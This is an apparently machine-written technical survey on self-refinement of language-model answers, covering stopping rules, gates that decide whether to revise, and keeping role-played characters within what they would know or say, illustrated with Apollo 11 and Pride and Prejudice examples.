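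The contrast between the tasks probably comes from the sources. An abstract is short and almost all of it is relevant to the claim, whereas a privacy policy has many passages that are nearly relevant. The science task's instructions also discouraged extra explanation and asked for quotations.

As in the 2023 concept-coverage test, part of the gain did not require revision. Including the fault descriptions in GPT-4.1's first prompt raised recall on scientific claims from 0.63 to 0.74, as much as all five rounds of revision added afterward. On privacy questions, it raised recall by only one point.

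### Comparing the stopping rules

| Rule | When it works | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after a fixed number of rounds | Most answers need about the same amount of work | Good answers get needless rewrites and weak ones stop too soon |
| Stop when the list is empty | The checker has a fixed set of expected facts | A checker that can always think of something more never returns an empty list |
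| Stop when a round brings no net gain | The scores are reliable | A judge's mistake can look like a gain or a loss |
| Stop at a length limit | The reader has little time or space | The model may cut correct facts to make room |
| Let the model decide | The model can tell when its answer is complete | It may stop early or keep changing a finished answer |

A fixed number of rounds is the simplest rule, and the right number is usually small. GPT-4.1 made most of its gains on the privacy and science tasks within three rounds. Nathani, Wang and colleagues (2023) got their best results in *MAF* with two rounds, and they called going too far "over-refining". On a set of reading questions, ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 70.7 to 45.5 percent after four rounds of Self-Refine. When the researchers used the answer key to stop each question once it was right, accuracy rose to 73.2 percent, so the extra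 rounds had turned many correct answers into wrong ones.

Stopping when the list is empty suits guided refinement better, but is harder with several checkers. Nathani and colleagues used a separate checker for each kind of error, and could not stop when just one of them found nothing. A revision prompted by another checker can still remove a step after the checker for missing steps has finished. All the checkers should therefore review the same version, and the loop should end only if none of them finds an error.

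A rule based on net gain compares each new version with the best one so far. *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* works out when another round is worth paying for. Let x be the current score from 0 to 1, x′ the best score after one more round, β the value of a perfect score and c the cost of a round. The loop should stop when:

β × (expected x′ − x) ≤ c

If a perfect answer is worth one dollar and a round costs one cent, another round is worth running only if it is expected to raise the score by more than 0.01. The system keeps the best version so far, so a bad round wastes money but doesn't make the answer worse. If the expected gain also shrinks as the score rises, the best policy is to stop once the score reaches a threshold that is the same in every round.

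The researchers estimated this level for Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.1 Codex Mini, then tested it on 50 new coding tasks. After subtracting costs, using this level gave better results than any fixed number of rounds from one to six. But prose lacks the tests that measure a program's speed and correctness, so its score is only a judge's estimate. If that estimate is noisy, keeping the highest-scoring version will sometimes mean keeping one that scored well by chance instead of a better one.

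A program can also stop when the text barely changes. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 polish 50 abstracts for ten rounds while preserving their content. They counted a text as settled once two revisions in a row each changed less than 2 percent of its characters and changed its word count by less than 3 percent. Every abstract settled, on average after one to three rounds.

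Stopping when the text settles works for polishing, but it can mislead when facts are missing. A model that cannot supply a date may return the same text every time, so the text counts as settled even though the date is still missing. Wu and colleagues never asked GPT-5.5 to add anything, so their results do not show how quickly a text settles when the model has facts to add.

Of these rules, only a length limit directly limits reading time, but it should guide the choice of missing facts as well as the rewrite. If the limit leaves room for two more facts, the checker should send the two most important. Sending ten and asking for the same length forces the model to pack too many facts into the same space, which made the Chain of Density summaries less coherent.

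The model's own decision is the least reliable rule for completeness: the models that Lee and colleagues tested on RefineBench usually stopped too soon.

### A three-round example

Suppose the Apollo 11 draft covers six of the ten expected facts. In the first round, the model adds the landing site and Michael Collins. In the second, it adds the splashdown and the lunar samples, so the answer covers all ten and the checker's list is empty.

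The system has a fixed limit of three rounds, however, so it asks a different checker to look for anything else worth including. That checker suggests the height of the rocket, Armstrong's earlier career and the recovery ship. All three facts are true, and the model writes:

> Apollo 11 lifted off on 16 July 1969 on a Saturn V, a rocket 111 meters tall. Its lunar module, the Eagle, landed in the Moon's Sea of Tranquility on 20 July. Neil Armstrong, a former test pilot, was the first person to walk on the Moon, and Buzz Aldrin followed him. The crew splashed down in the Pacific Ocean on 24 July with about 21.5 kilograms of lunar rock and soil, and the USS Hornet picked them up.

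Collins has disappeared. The scores are:

| Version | Expected facts | True claims | Share of claims that were expected | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 6 of 10 | 6 of 6 | 100% | 45 |
| Round 1 | 8 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 100% | 55 |
| Round 2 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 100% | 76 |
| Round 3 | 9 of 10 | 12 of 12 | 75% | 84 |

The system should reject the third round and return the second version. Precision can't be the basis for this choice because it is 100 percent in every version, and neither can the number of true claims, which is highest in the rejected version. A system that always returns its last version, or that counts every true addition as a gain, would give the reader the worse answer.

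Stopping once the list of missing facts was empty would have prevented the third round, and checking for a net gain would have ruled out its result. An 80-word limit would also have ruled it out, but a 60-word limit would have ruled out the second round's result too, leaving the answer with only eight facts.

If the third version had kept Collins, it would have had all ten expected facts and three extra ones. The second version would still be the better choice because it gives the same ten facts in fewer words. A revision should therefore replace the earlier version only if it covers more of the expected facts.

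For most uses, it is sensible to allow two or three rounds, stop early if the list is empty, and keep the best version rather than the last. Choosing the best version means judging precision and length as well as coverage. Mahmoud and colleagues found that answers that met more of the items about what to include tended to be longer and contain more claims, while meeting items about what to avoid had no such link to length. A score that counts only items to include will therefore tend to favor the longest version.

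### Deciding whether to revise at all

Sometimes it is best not to revise at all. *When Hindsight is Not 20/20* (2024) found that asking a model to reflect on its answer did harm more often when its first answers were reliably right, and helped on harder questions.

One remedy is a gate, a small classifier that decides from the first answer whether to revise it. In September 2026, Zhang compared gates with the simpler policies of always keeping the first answer and always revising it. The gates used signals such as the model's confidence and whether its answer was in the right format. The table shows accuracy in three of the 82 combinations of model and task, all without outside feedback.

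| Model and task | Keep the first answer | Always revise | Use the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, yes-or-no questions | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, grade-school math | 17.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, cause and effect | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% |

The gate helped in the first case, made almost no difference in the second, and lost the whole gain from revision in the third. If Llama's gated answers were compared only with its first answers, the gate would appear to add 26 points, but nearly all of that gain came from revising. Zhang calls the gate results exploratory because the saved records do not confirm that the test data were always separate from the data used to choose the gates.

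*Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) found a similar pattern with selective checking. Of 1,281 finished answers, 95.7 percent were correct before checking. Checking all of them lowered accuracy to 94.6 percent, a net loss of about 14 correct answers, while selective checking kept it at 95.7 percent. On mathematics problems where the model had run out of room before finishing, checking got 48.7 percent correct, compared with 43.0 percent for letting the model continue. Visibly unfinished answers are much better candidates for revision than answers that look complete.

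Another approach is to revise the answer first and then decide whether to accept the revision. This saves no computation, but the decision is based on more information. In *The ART of LLM Refinement*, Shridhar, Sinha and colleagues (2024) used a small model to generate questions about an answer to determine whether it needed revision, and then to rank the revision against the original. This method scored five points higher than ordinary self-refinement on two reasoning tasks.

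Huang and Deng (2026), in *CounterRefine*, added a search for new evidence in March 2026. Their system works on short factual answers:

1. The model answers a question from web search results.
2. The system searches again, this time with the answer included in the query.
3. The model decides to keep or revise its answer, and has to quote evidence for any change.
4. A program rejects a revision that has no evidence, has the wrong form, or shares too few words with the quotation.

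When asked who won an oceanography award in 2018, the model first answered Collin Roesler. The second search found a list of winners that named Annick Bricaud, and the model changed its answer.

On 4,326 questions, the system raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy from 63.7 to 67.7 percent and GPT-5's from 67.3 to 73.1 percent. It changed only 5.6 percent of Claude's answers, and 180 of those changes were for the better and 8 for the worse. Some of the improvement must come from the extra search, and removing single parts of the system made little difference in a smaller test. Even so, the ratio of good changes to bad was far better than in the unguided revisions above.

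A model can also learn to make the decision itself. Han, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, trained two models to revise their reasoning while still working on an answer, a method they call proactive self-refinement. The revisions could correct an error, fill in a missing detail, improve a solution or return to the question. During training, the researchers compared each answer that contained a revision with the average quality of several answers written without one:

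- An answer that was clearly better earned 1 point.
- An answer that was clearly worse lost 1 point.
- An answer of about the same quality lost half a point.

The last rule penalizes needless revision, so revising is worthwhile only when improvement is likely enough. Even if a revision never made an answer worse, its probability p of making the answer better would have to be more than one in three, because 1 × p must exceed 0.5 × (1 − p).

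Han and colleagues raised average results over ten tasks from 60.9 to 69.1 for Qwen3-8B and from 55.9 to 61.7 for Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen3-8B used 41.6 percent fewer tokens, while Qwen2.5-7B used 8.4 percent more. Only instructing the models to revise as they went lowered the averages to 51.4 and 40.2. Rewarding Qwen2.5-7B for every revision, whether or not it helped, gave an average of just 56.2, so nearly all of that model's gain depended on penalizing bad and pointless changes.

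Nine of the ten tasks had answers that could be marked right or wrong, and the tenth, summarization, was scored by similarity to a reference. Ordinary self-refinement alone raised Qwen3-8B's score to 65.0, accounting for about half of the total gain. The models also had no list of missing facts, so the experiment does not show whether they would learn to refuse a true but unnecessary addition that a checker requested.

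## Revising answers given in character

When a model answers as a character, such as a figure from a novel, a historical person or a patient in a training exercise, it should leave out some true facts. The character may not know a fact, may want to hide it, or may be speaking before the event happens in the story. An ordinary checker would list all of these facts as missing, and adding them would make the answer more complete but less faithful to the character. The revision also has to keep the character's voice and agree with what the character said earlier.

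### True facts that do not belong in the answer

*Staying In Character* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a Sherlock Holmes novel. Holmes correctly deduces a messenger's background, but a model playing Inspector Lestrade should not confirm it, because Lestrade was not in the room. *TimeChara* (2024) describes the same problem with events that haven't happened yet, as when a model playing Harry Potter in his fifth year at school mentions Ginny Weasley as his wife. People may talk to a character from the middle of a story to avoid spoilers.

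Secrets matter most when a model plays a patient for trainee doctors to interview. *LLMs Can Simulate Standardized Patients via Agent Coevolution* (2024) instructs its judge to favor replies that disclose nothing forbidden and don't give too many results at once. If the patient volunteers everything after one question, the trainee gets no practice at asking. *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (2026) includes checks for replies that reveal hidden information unnecessarily. Before a model grades the trainee, the paper's method also removes from the case any information that stayed hidden. Likewise, a checker shouldn't list a fact as missing if the patient was right to withhold it.

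Some scoring rules already penalize both omission and excess. The top score for character knowledge in *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026) requires a reply to use all the relevant knowledge while respecting its limits. *Controlling and Assessing Appropriate Persona Use in LLM-based Dialogue Generation* (2026) has a five-point scale for how a reply uses facts about the speaker:

| Score | Use of the speaker's facts |
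|---|---|
| 5 | Only suitable facts |
| 4 | No facts, when none are suitable |
| 3 | A mixture of suitable and unsuitable facts |
| 2 | No suitable facts, although some exist |
| 1 | Only unsuitable facts |

On this scale, a reply that mixes in an unsuitable fact scores higher than one that leaves out a suitable fact. That may be reasonable for small talk, where an unsuitable fact is only off-topic, but a reply that reveals a secret or a spoiler should score lower than one that leaves out a suitable fact.

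*Quantifying and Optimizing Global Faithfulness in Persona-driven Role-playing* (2024) has a simpler rule. The reply must reflect every statement about the character that is relevant to the question and avoid contradicting the irrelevant ones. The rule has no separate case for relevant facts that the character would hide.

### An example from *Pride and Prejudice*

Suppose a model plays Elizabeth Bennet, the heroine of Jane Austen's novel. She has just come home from Kent, where a letter from Mr. Darcy told her the truth about George Wickham, a charming officer. A neighbor asks what she knows about Wickham. Earlier in the conversation, she said that she had met him only last autumn. The draft is:

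> Mr. Wickham is an officer in the militia at Meryton, and his manners please everyone.

A checker that has the whole novel lists three missing facts:

> - Wickham's father was steward to the late Mr. Darcy.
> - Wickham tried to elope with Darcy's sister, Georgiana.
> - Wickham runs away with Elizabeth's sister Lydia.

Elizabeth knows about Georgiana, but Darcy told her in confidence. Lydia does not run away with Wickham until later that summer. A bad revision includes everything on the list:

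> Mr. Wickham, whom I have known since childhood, is a militia officer with agreeable manners. He is the son of the late Mr. Darcy's steward. He attempted to elope with Georgiana Darcy and subsequently eloped with my sister Lydia.

Besides revealing a secret and a future event, this contradicts what Elizabeth said about meeting Wickham last autumn, and it reads like an encyclopedia entry. A good revision adds only the first fact:

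> Mr. Wickham is an officer in the militia at Meryton, and his manners please everyone. His father, I understand, was steward to the late Mr. Darcy.

Ordinary coverage scores the bad revision above the good one. Including the two facts already in the draft, the bad revision has all five expected facts and the good one has three. The checker would also list Georgiana and Lydia as missing again in the next round, so a system that stops only when the list is empty would keep prompting the model to add them.

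Two separate scores fix this:

share stated = facts in the answer that the character would say / all facts that the character would say

share withheld = unsuitable facts left out / all unsuitable facts

| Version | Share stated | Share withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | 2 of 3 | 2 of 2 |
| Bad revision | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Good revision | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 |

Both scores are necessary because a character who says nothing would get full marks for withholding. Tang and colleagues combine two similar scores with a weighted harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low and zero if either is zero, so the bad revision would score zero.

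### A checker's form with four fields

To produce the good revision, the checker needs to record more than the missing fact. Here is a form for the three facts about Wickham:

| Fact | Source | Does she know it now? | Would she say it here? |
|---|---|---|---|
| His father was the late Mr. Darcy's steward | Miss Bingley's remarks at the Netherfield ball | Yes | Yes, it is no secret |
| He tried to elope with Georgiana | Darcy's letter | Yes | No, Darcy told her in confidence |
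| He runs away with Lydia | Jane's letters, later in the novel | No, it has not happened | No |

The first three fields follow Tang and colleagues, who label each fact from a novel with its source scene, the characters who can know it, and the reason they can. A character can know something by taking part in an event, by seeing or hearing it, by belonging to a group in which it is public, or because everyone in that world knows it. The checker should write down which of these reasons applies, since a "yes" alone is hard to verify.

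Li and Wu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement for Long-Horizon Role-Playing Dialogue*, also record when each event happens in the story, which helps with the third field. The fourth field comes from the work on simulated patients, who know their own histories but should not volunteer all of them. These studies support the individual fields, but nobody seems to have tested the complete form.

Only facts with "yes" in both of the last two fields should go to the model that revises the answer. Keeping the others out of its prompt is safer, because a model that can read a secret may repeat it. The checker still needs those facts after the rewrite, to look for leaks. If it is unclear whether the character knows a fact, the fact should stay off the list, since a small omission usually does less harm than including something the character could not know.

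Some answers in the fourth field need a condition, such as "only if the doctor asks directly". If the character would lie, the form should include the lie so that a later check does not correct it. The third and fourth fields also go out of date. Elizabeth will know about Lydia by the end of the summer, and she would tell her sister Jane things she would not tell a neighbor. The checker should review the third field whenever the scene changes and the fourth before every reply.

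### Limiting what the character can look up

Tang and colleagues' system, ReverieMem, uses this kind of record when it writes a reply, and part of its method resembles making a missing-fact list:

1. It finds scenes that the character was in, stored as summaries in the character's own voice.
2. It writes questions about what those scenes leave out.
3. It searches for answers only among facts that the character can know.
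4. It repeats the search until it has enough for a reply or reaches a limit.
5. It writes the reply, or has the character say in their own voice that they don't know.

The researchers tested it using only gpt-5-mini, on 4,386 multiple-choice questions about eight novels. The character could know the answer to 2,442 of these questions, and for the other 1,944 the correct choice was that the character could not answer.

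| System | Correct when the character could know | Correct when the character could not |
|---|---|---|
| Character description, no search | 36.4% | 38.2% |
| Ordinary search of the book | 63.8% | 10.0% |
| ReverieMem | 68.1% | 81.2% |
| ReverieMem, no limit on who knows what | 55.0% | 49.8% |
| ReverieMem, no stored facts | 10.8% | 93.1% |

Ordinary search helped the model with facts the character knew, but it also made the model answer nine in ten of the questions it should have declined. A checker that searches a whole book for missing facts would probably cause the same problem. The last row shows the opposite fault, where the character knows almost nothing and so rarely says too much.

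The comparison favors ReverieMem in one respect, because the labels for who can know each fact both determined the correct answers and limited what the system could look up. The researchers verified these labels themselves and discarded ambiguous cases, so the result shows that accurate labels are useful, but not how well a system would do on a new story with unchecked labels. Each question also offered "I cannot answer this from my own knowledge" as an option, a cue that a character in conversation would not have.

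### Early work on what a character should not know

In *Character-LLM*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced a way to train a model playing a character not to show knowledge the character would lack. They trained a separate copy of the 7-billion-parameter model LLaMA for each of nine characters, including Beethoven, Cleopatra and Lord Voldemort. They trained each copy on between 1,400 and 2,200 invented scenes based on its character's life.

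A few of these were "protective scenes", in which someone keeps asking the character about something outside their world and the character reacts with confusion. An ancient Roman, for example, should be confused by a request to write Python code. If the character answers the request instead, Shao and colleagues call it "character hallucination". It differs from ordinary hallucination because the code could be correct. They found that a small number of protective scenes also changed how the models responded to new questions of this kind. The models still had the knowledge but had learned to act as though they lacked it.

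In *Revealing and Mitigating the Challenge of Detecting Character Knowledge Errors*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2024) tested the same nine characters. They took 495 true facts from the characters' Wikipedia pages and had GPT-4o turn each into two faulty questions, 990 in total. Human reviewers checked the questions.

One version contained a mistake that the character should correct. For example, a question to Beethoven named his friend Karl Amenda as his violin and viola teacher, instead of his relative Franz Rovantini. The other version referred to something beyond the character's knowledge. Martin Luther King Jr. had to say whether he was the son of Guido van Rossum, the creator of the Python programming language. The right response was confusion or refusal. If King replied that he was not the son of Python's creator, his answer would be true but would imply that he knew what Python was.

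None of the 21 models scored above 65 percent on either kind of question. The researchers then compared several methods on three models, with DeepSeek-V2 as the judge. The table gives average accuracy over both kinds of question.

| Method | GPT-3.5 | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 24.5% | 42.6% | 22.5% |
| Self-reflection | 25.1% | 43.0% | 22.9% |
| Search and worked examples | 73.1% | 71.0% | 55.3% |
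| Self-recollection and self-doubt | 80.1% | 78.1% | 72.0% |

Self-reflection, in which the model reviewed its first answer and wrote a new one, barely helped. For Llama-3-8B, average accuracy changed little because it rose from 27.0 to 34.6 percent on mistakes that the character could correct but fell from 58.2 to 51.5 percent on things that the character could not know.

Zhang and colleagues' own method, self-recollection and self-doubt, has four steps. The model first restates who the character is. It then writes three memories related to the question and uses them to search the character's Wikipedia page. Next, it criticizes the question from the character's point of view. Finally, it answers the question with all of this material and some worked examples in its prompt.

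Self-reflection had neither the search nor the examples, so comparing the new method with it is unfair. Compared with a method that had both, the new method scored about 7 points higher for GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-8B and 17 points higher for Qwen2-7B.

Search and worked examples also helped with different problems. With GPT-3.5, search raised accuracy on correctable mistakes from 23.8 to 47.1 percent, but raised accuracy on things beyond the character's knowledge only from 25.3 to 28.5 percent. Worked examples raised accuracy on things beyond the character's knowledge to 61.4 percent and barely changed accuracy on correctable mistakes. Looking up facts about Beethoven does not show which things he didn't know, so a checker needs to record the facts and the limits of his knowledge separately.

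These models are old, but the 2026 results for gpt-5-mini show that the problem has not disappeared.

### The closest tests of a list in role-play

No published study seems to have given a role-playing model a list of missing facts and measured what the revision added, lost or leaked, although the medical-education literature may contain one on simulated patients. The evidence therefore comes from other tasks. Question-answering results, mainly from RefineBench, suggest that a role-playing model would add most of the facts on a correct list, and results from revised research reports suggest that it might also drop correct content. For historical figures, the tests by Shao and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues cover how models answer questions, not how they revise from a list.

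Two studies from 2024 do test revision in character directly, but with other kinds of list. Louie, Nandi and colleagues (2024), in *Roleplay-doh*, had GPT-4 play patients for trainee counselors. Experienced counselors wrote rules for each patient's behavior, such as responding to encouragement with hesitation. In a pilot test, 55 of 276 replies, or 20 percent, broke the rules or did not suit the conversation. The researchers then added a checking procedure:

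1. A model turns each rule into short yes-or-no questions.
2. It adds general questions about whether the reply is coherent and consistent.
3. It answers each question with yes, no or "not applicable".
4. If any answer is no, it rewrites the reply with the results in view.

A "not applicable" option prevents the model from correcting a reply that needs no correction. For example, a model playing a patient should not hesitate over encouragement when nobody has offered any. A missing-fact list needs a similar option for facts that don't belong in the current reply.

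Counselors compared replies with and without this procedure in 40 cases where GPT-4 had originally made a mistake. The checked reply followed the rules better in 14 cases and worse in 2. The number of awkward replies fell from six to one. Overall, the counselors preferred the checked reply in 12 cases and the unchecked one in 6. Because the researchers chose cases that had gone wrong, these figures do not measure how often checking would help or do harm in an ordinary conversation.

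A simpler version, which skipped the first two steps and did not test whether a rule applied, rarely produced better replies. This agrees with the finding from question answering that models judge more accurately when they check one item at a time.

The rules show why coverage is a poor goal for a simulated patient. In a study with 25 counselors, 14 of the patients they created had a rule to be brief or not share too much. The counselors found patients without such rules too articulate and forthcoming. But 19 patients had a rule to describe their feelings in detail, so a checker could not simply score shorter replies higher either.

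The other study, *Mitigating Hallucination in Fictional Character Role-Play* (Sadeq, Xie and colleagues, 2024), used a list of claims to remove. Its method, RoleFact, has a model answer as a character from a film or play, splits the answer into single claims and compares each one with passages from the script. If the passages don't support a claim, the model judges several times from memory whether the story does, and the claim stays if enough of those judgments support it. The model then receives a list of the remaining unsupported claims and rewrites the answer without them.

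With GPT-3.5, errors involving future events fell from 26.5 to 14.7 per 100 replies in interviews about particular scenes, and from 57.2 to 38.5 when the model had to continue a dialogue from the script. Some errors may have survived because the check from memory covered the whole story without a cutoff, so a true statement about the ending could pass even if the character was still in the opening scene. The third field of the form is meant to catch such statements.

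### Keeping the voice and agreeing with earlier turns

RoleFact's results also show that a revision can preserve a character's voice. People rated 200 replies on a scale from one to seven:

| Version | Factuality | Informativeness | Voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reply | 4.9 | 5.8 | 5.2 |
| Rewritten to keep only facts in the retrieved passages | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.3 |
| RoleFact | 6.1 | 5.7 | 5.3 |

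The strict rewrite was about as accurate as RoleFact but sounded less like the character and was less informative. Sadeq and colleagues link the weaker character voice to cases where the retrieved passages lacked the necessary information. Restricting a revision to sourced facts is a sensible safeguard against invention in ordinary question answering, but it can do more harm in role-play, because a character's talk includes opinions, jokes and feelings that no passage supports.

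A checker can reduce this risk by wording the listed facts neutrally and giving the model separate samples of the character's speech. ReverieMem similarly stores excerpts that show how a character behaves in different situations, such as Lestrade when he defers to Holmes, and chooses one to guide the reply. Removing these excerpts lowered a personality rating from 4.93 to 3.30 out of 5. Knowledge accuracy barely changed, from 4.88 to 4.80, so checking only the facts would have missed the decline in personality.

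Contradictions between turns also need a separate check. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a judge model reads the conversation so far and a new line, then lists any of the speaker's earlier lines that clearly conflict with the new one. This check would catch the bad Wickham revision, because Elizabeth cannot have known him since childhood if she met him last autumn.

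A character's statements can conflict without either being a mistake. Early in *Pride and Prejudice*, Elizabeth defends Wickham, but after Darcy's letter she thinks he is a scoundrel. A checker that made her later answers agree with her earlier opinion would contradict the plot. Before marking a conflict as an error, the checker should look for something that changed the character's mind between the two statements, or a reason for the character to lie.

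The conversation record must also contain the final revision, not the draft. Otherwise the model will check its next reply against text the other person never read.

### Repairing the character instead of one reply

If a character keeps forgetting the same event, correcting each reply doesn't fix the cause. Li and Wu give the example of a character who overlooks an earlier disagreement. The system may never have stored the disagreement, the search may have failed to find it, or the model may not have used it. A list of missing facts would correct the current reply in all three cases, but the next one could fail in the same way.

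Their system repairs three things: the character's memory, the permanent instructions for playing the character, and the rules for choosing what goes into each prompt. It works in cycles:

1. It generates test conversations and looks for faulty replies, citing evidence for each fault.
2. It proposes small changes to the part that seems responsible, with making no change as one of the options.
3. It tests each change on the scene that went wrong and on scenes where the character had behaved well.
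4. It keeps changes that help and uses the record of successes and failures to improve its own rules for making repairs.

The scenes that went well matter because a repair can suppress good behavior. For example, if a character becomes affectionate too quickly, a general instruction to be less affectionate would fix this but spoil later scenes in which the affection is mutual. The system also never changes the character's basic facts, and it keeps events from one story out of the character's other stories.

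In November 2026, Li and Wu reported a test with 50 original characters and five unnamed models. Each character had two 100-round conversations with each model before the repairs and two after. The share of bad replies fell from 14.00 percent (6,973 of 49,824) to 4.94 percent (2,459 of 49,793). In 600 blinded comparisons, people preferred the repaired version 294 times and the original 119 times, with 187 ties.

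Henan Chengxi Technology, the company that built the system, ran this test internally, with other AI agents playing the characters' conversation partners. The results do not separate the effect of better memory from that of better instructions or repair rules. They also cover every kind of bad reply, such as repetition and speaking for the other person, so they do not show how many missing facts the repairs restored.

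Bad replies fell by almost two-thirds, but people preferred the repaired version in slightly less than half of the comparisons and the other version in one in five. Much of what makes a reply good may be unrelated to the errors the system looks for.

### Training with feedback on character facts

A model can also learn from critiques during training and then work without them. *MEMROLE* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from November 2026. Its training material, built from 75 novels, gave each character a set of memories for every scene. Each memory had to come from an earlier scene where the character was physically present. On average, a reply used only 0.72 of these memories, which is another sign that a character should leave most of what they know unsaid.

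The model first learns from sample replies to consider the situation, choose relevant memories and plan a response. It then writes its own replies, and a frozen copy of the model compares them with the original text and criticizes them, following a list of weaknesses that the researchers found in the model's earlier replies. The frozen copy then predicts each next word of the reply with the criticism included in its input. Training moves the model's own predictions, made without the criticism, closer to these. When the model later plays a character, it needs neither the critic nor the original text.

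On 11 novels kept out of training, this raised the average score of Qwen3-32B from 49.05 to 64.25 out of 100, close to GPT-5.4's 64.45. GPT-5.5 was the judge. A breakdown for the smaller Qwen3-8B shows how much the critiques contributed:

| Training | Dialogue | Use of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Sample replies only | 46.8 | 47.2 |
| Plus critiques without the list of weaknesses | 49.4 | 50.8 |
| Plus critiques with the list | 51.7 | 54.8 |

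The list of weaknesses therefore provided about half of the gain from critiques. This supports using specific feedback in role-play, but the critiques were about how the model used memories and made decisions. None of the scores measures whether a reply included a particular set of missing facts.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (January 2026) used a simpler check in *Character-R1*. Before replying, the model has to name which of ten aspects of the character matter, such as knowledge, style or worldview, and describe them. It earns one reward for naming the right aspects, another for describing them in words that match a reference, and a third for a reply that resembles a reference reply. They trained the model on only 650 examples.

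The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B on the benchmark that supplied those examples. The best scores by any model were just under 5.

| Measure | Original model | Character-R1 | Character-R1 without naming aspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory consistency | 3.938 | 4.444 | 4.225 |
| Factual accuracy | 2.356 | 2.688 | 2.419 |
| Staying within the character's knowledge | 3.800 | 4.017 | 3.883 |
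| Human-likeness | 3.120 | 3.030 | 2.965 |

Naming the relevant aspects accounted for about four-fifths of the improvement in factual accuracy and two-fifths of the improvement in memory. Both results are encouraging for a checker that identifies what a character knows before it looks for what is missing from a reply. But factual accuracy was still the lowest of these scores, and the replies became slightly less human-like. On a second benchmark, which the researchers had not used for training, the average rose from 0.727 to 0.769, but the knowledge score fell from 0.904 to 0.896.

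A May follow-up, *CRPO* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), offers a possible reason why training can weaken a character's voice. A common training method scores each reply relative to others written for the same prompt. If all of them have lost the character's voice, the most sensible one still earns a reward, and the model learns to sound generic. *CRPO* instead scores voice separately, against the character's past results, and includes a reply written without the character's instructions as an example of what to avoid. A system that picks the best of several revisions could have the same problem, so it should compare each revision's voice with samples of the character's speech as well as with the other revisions.
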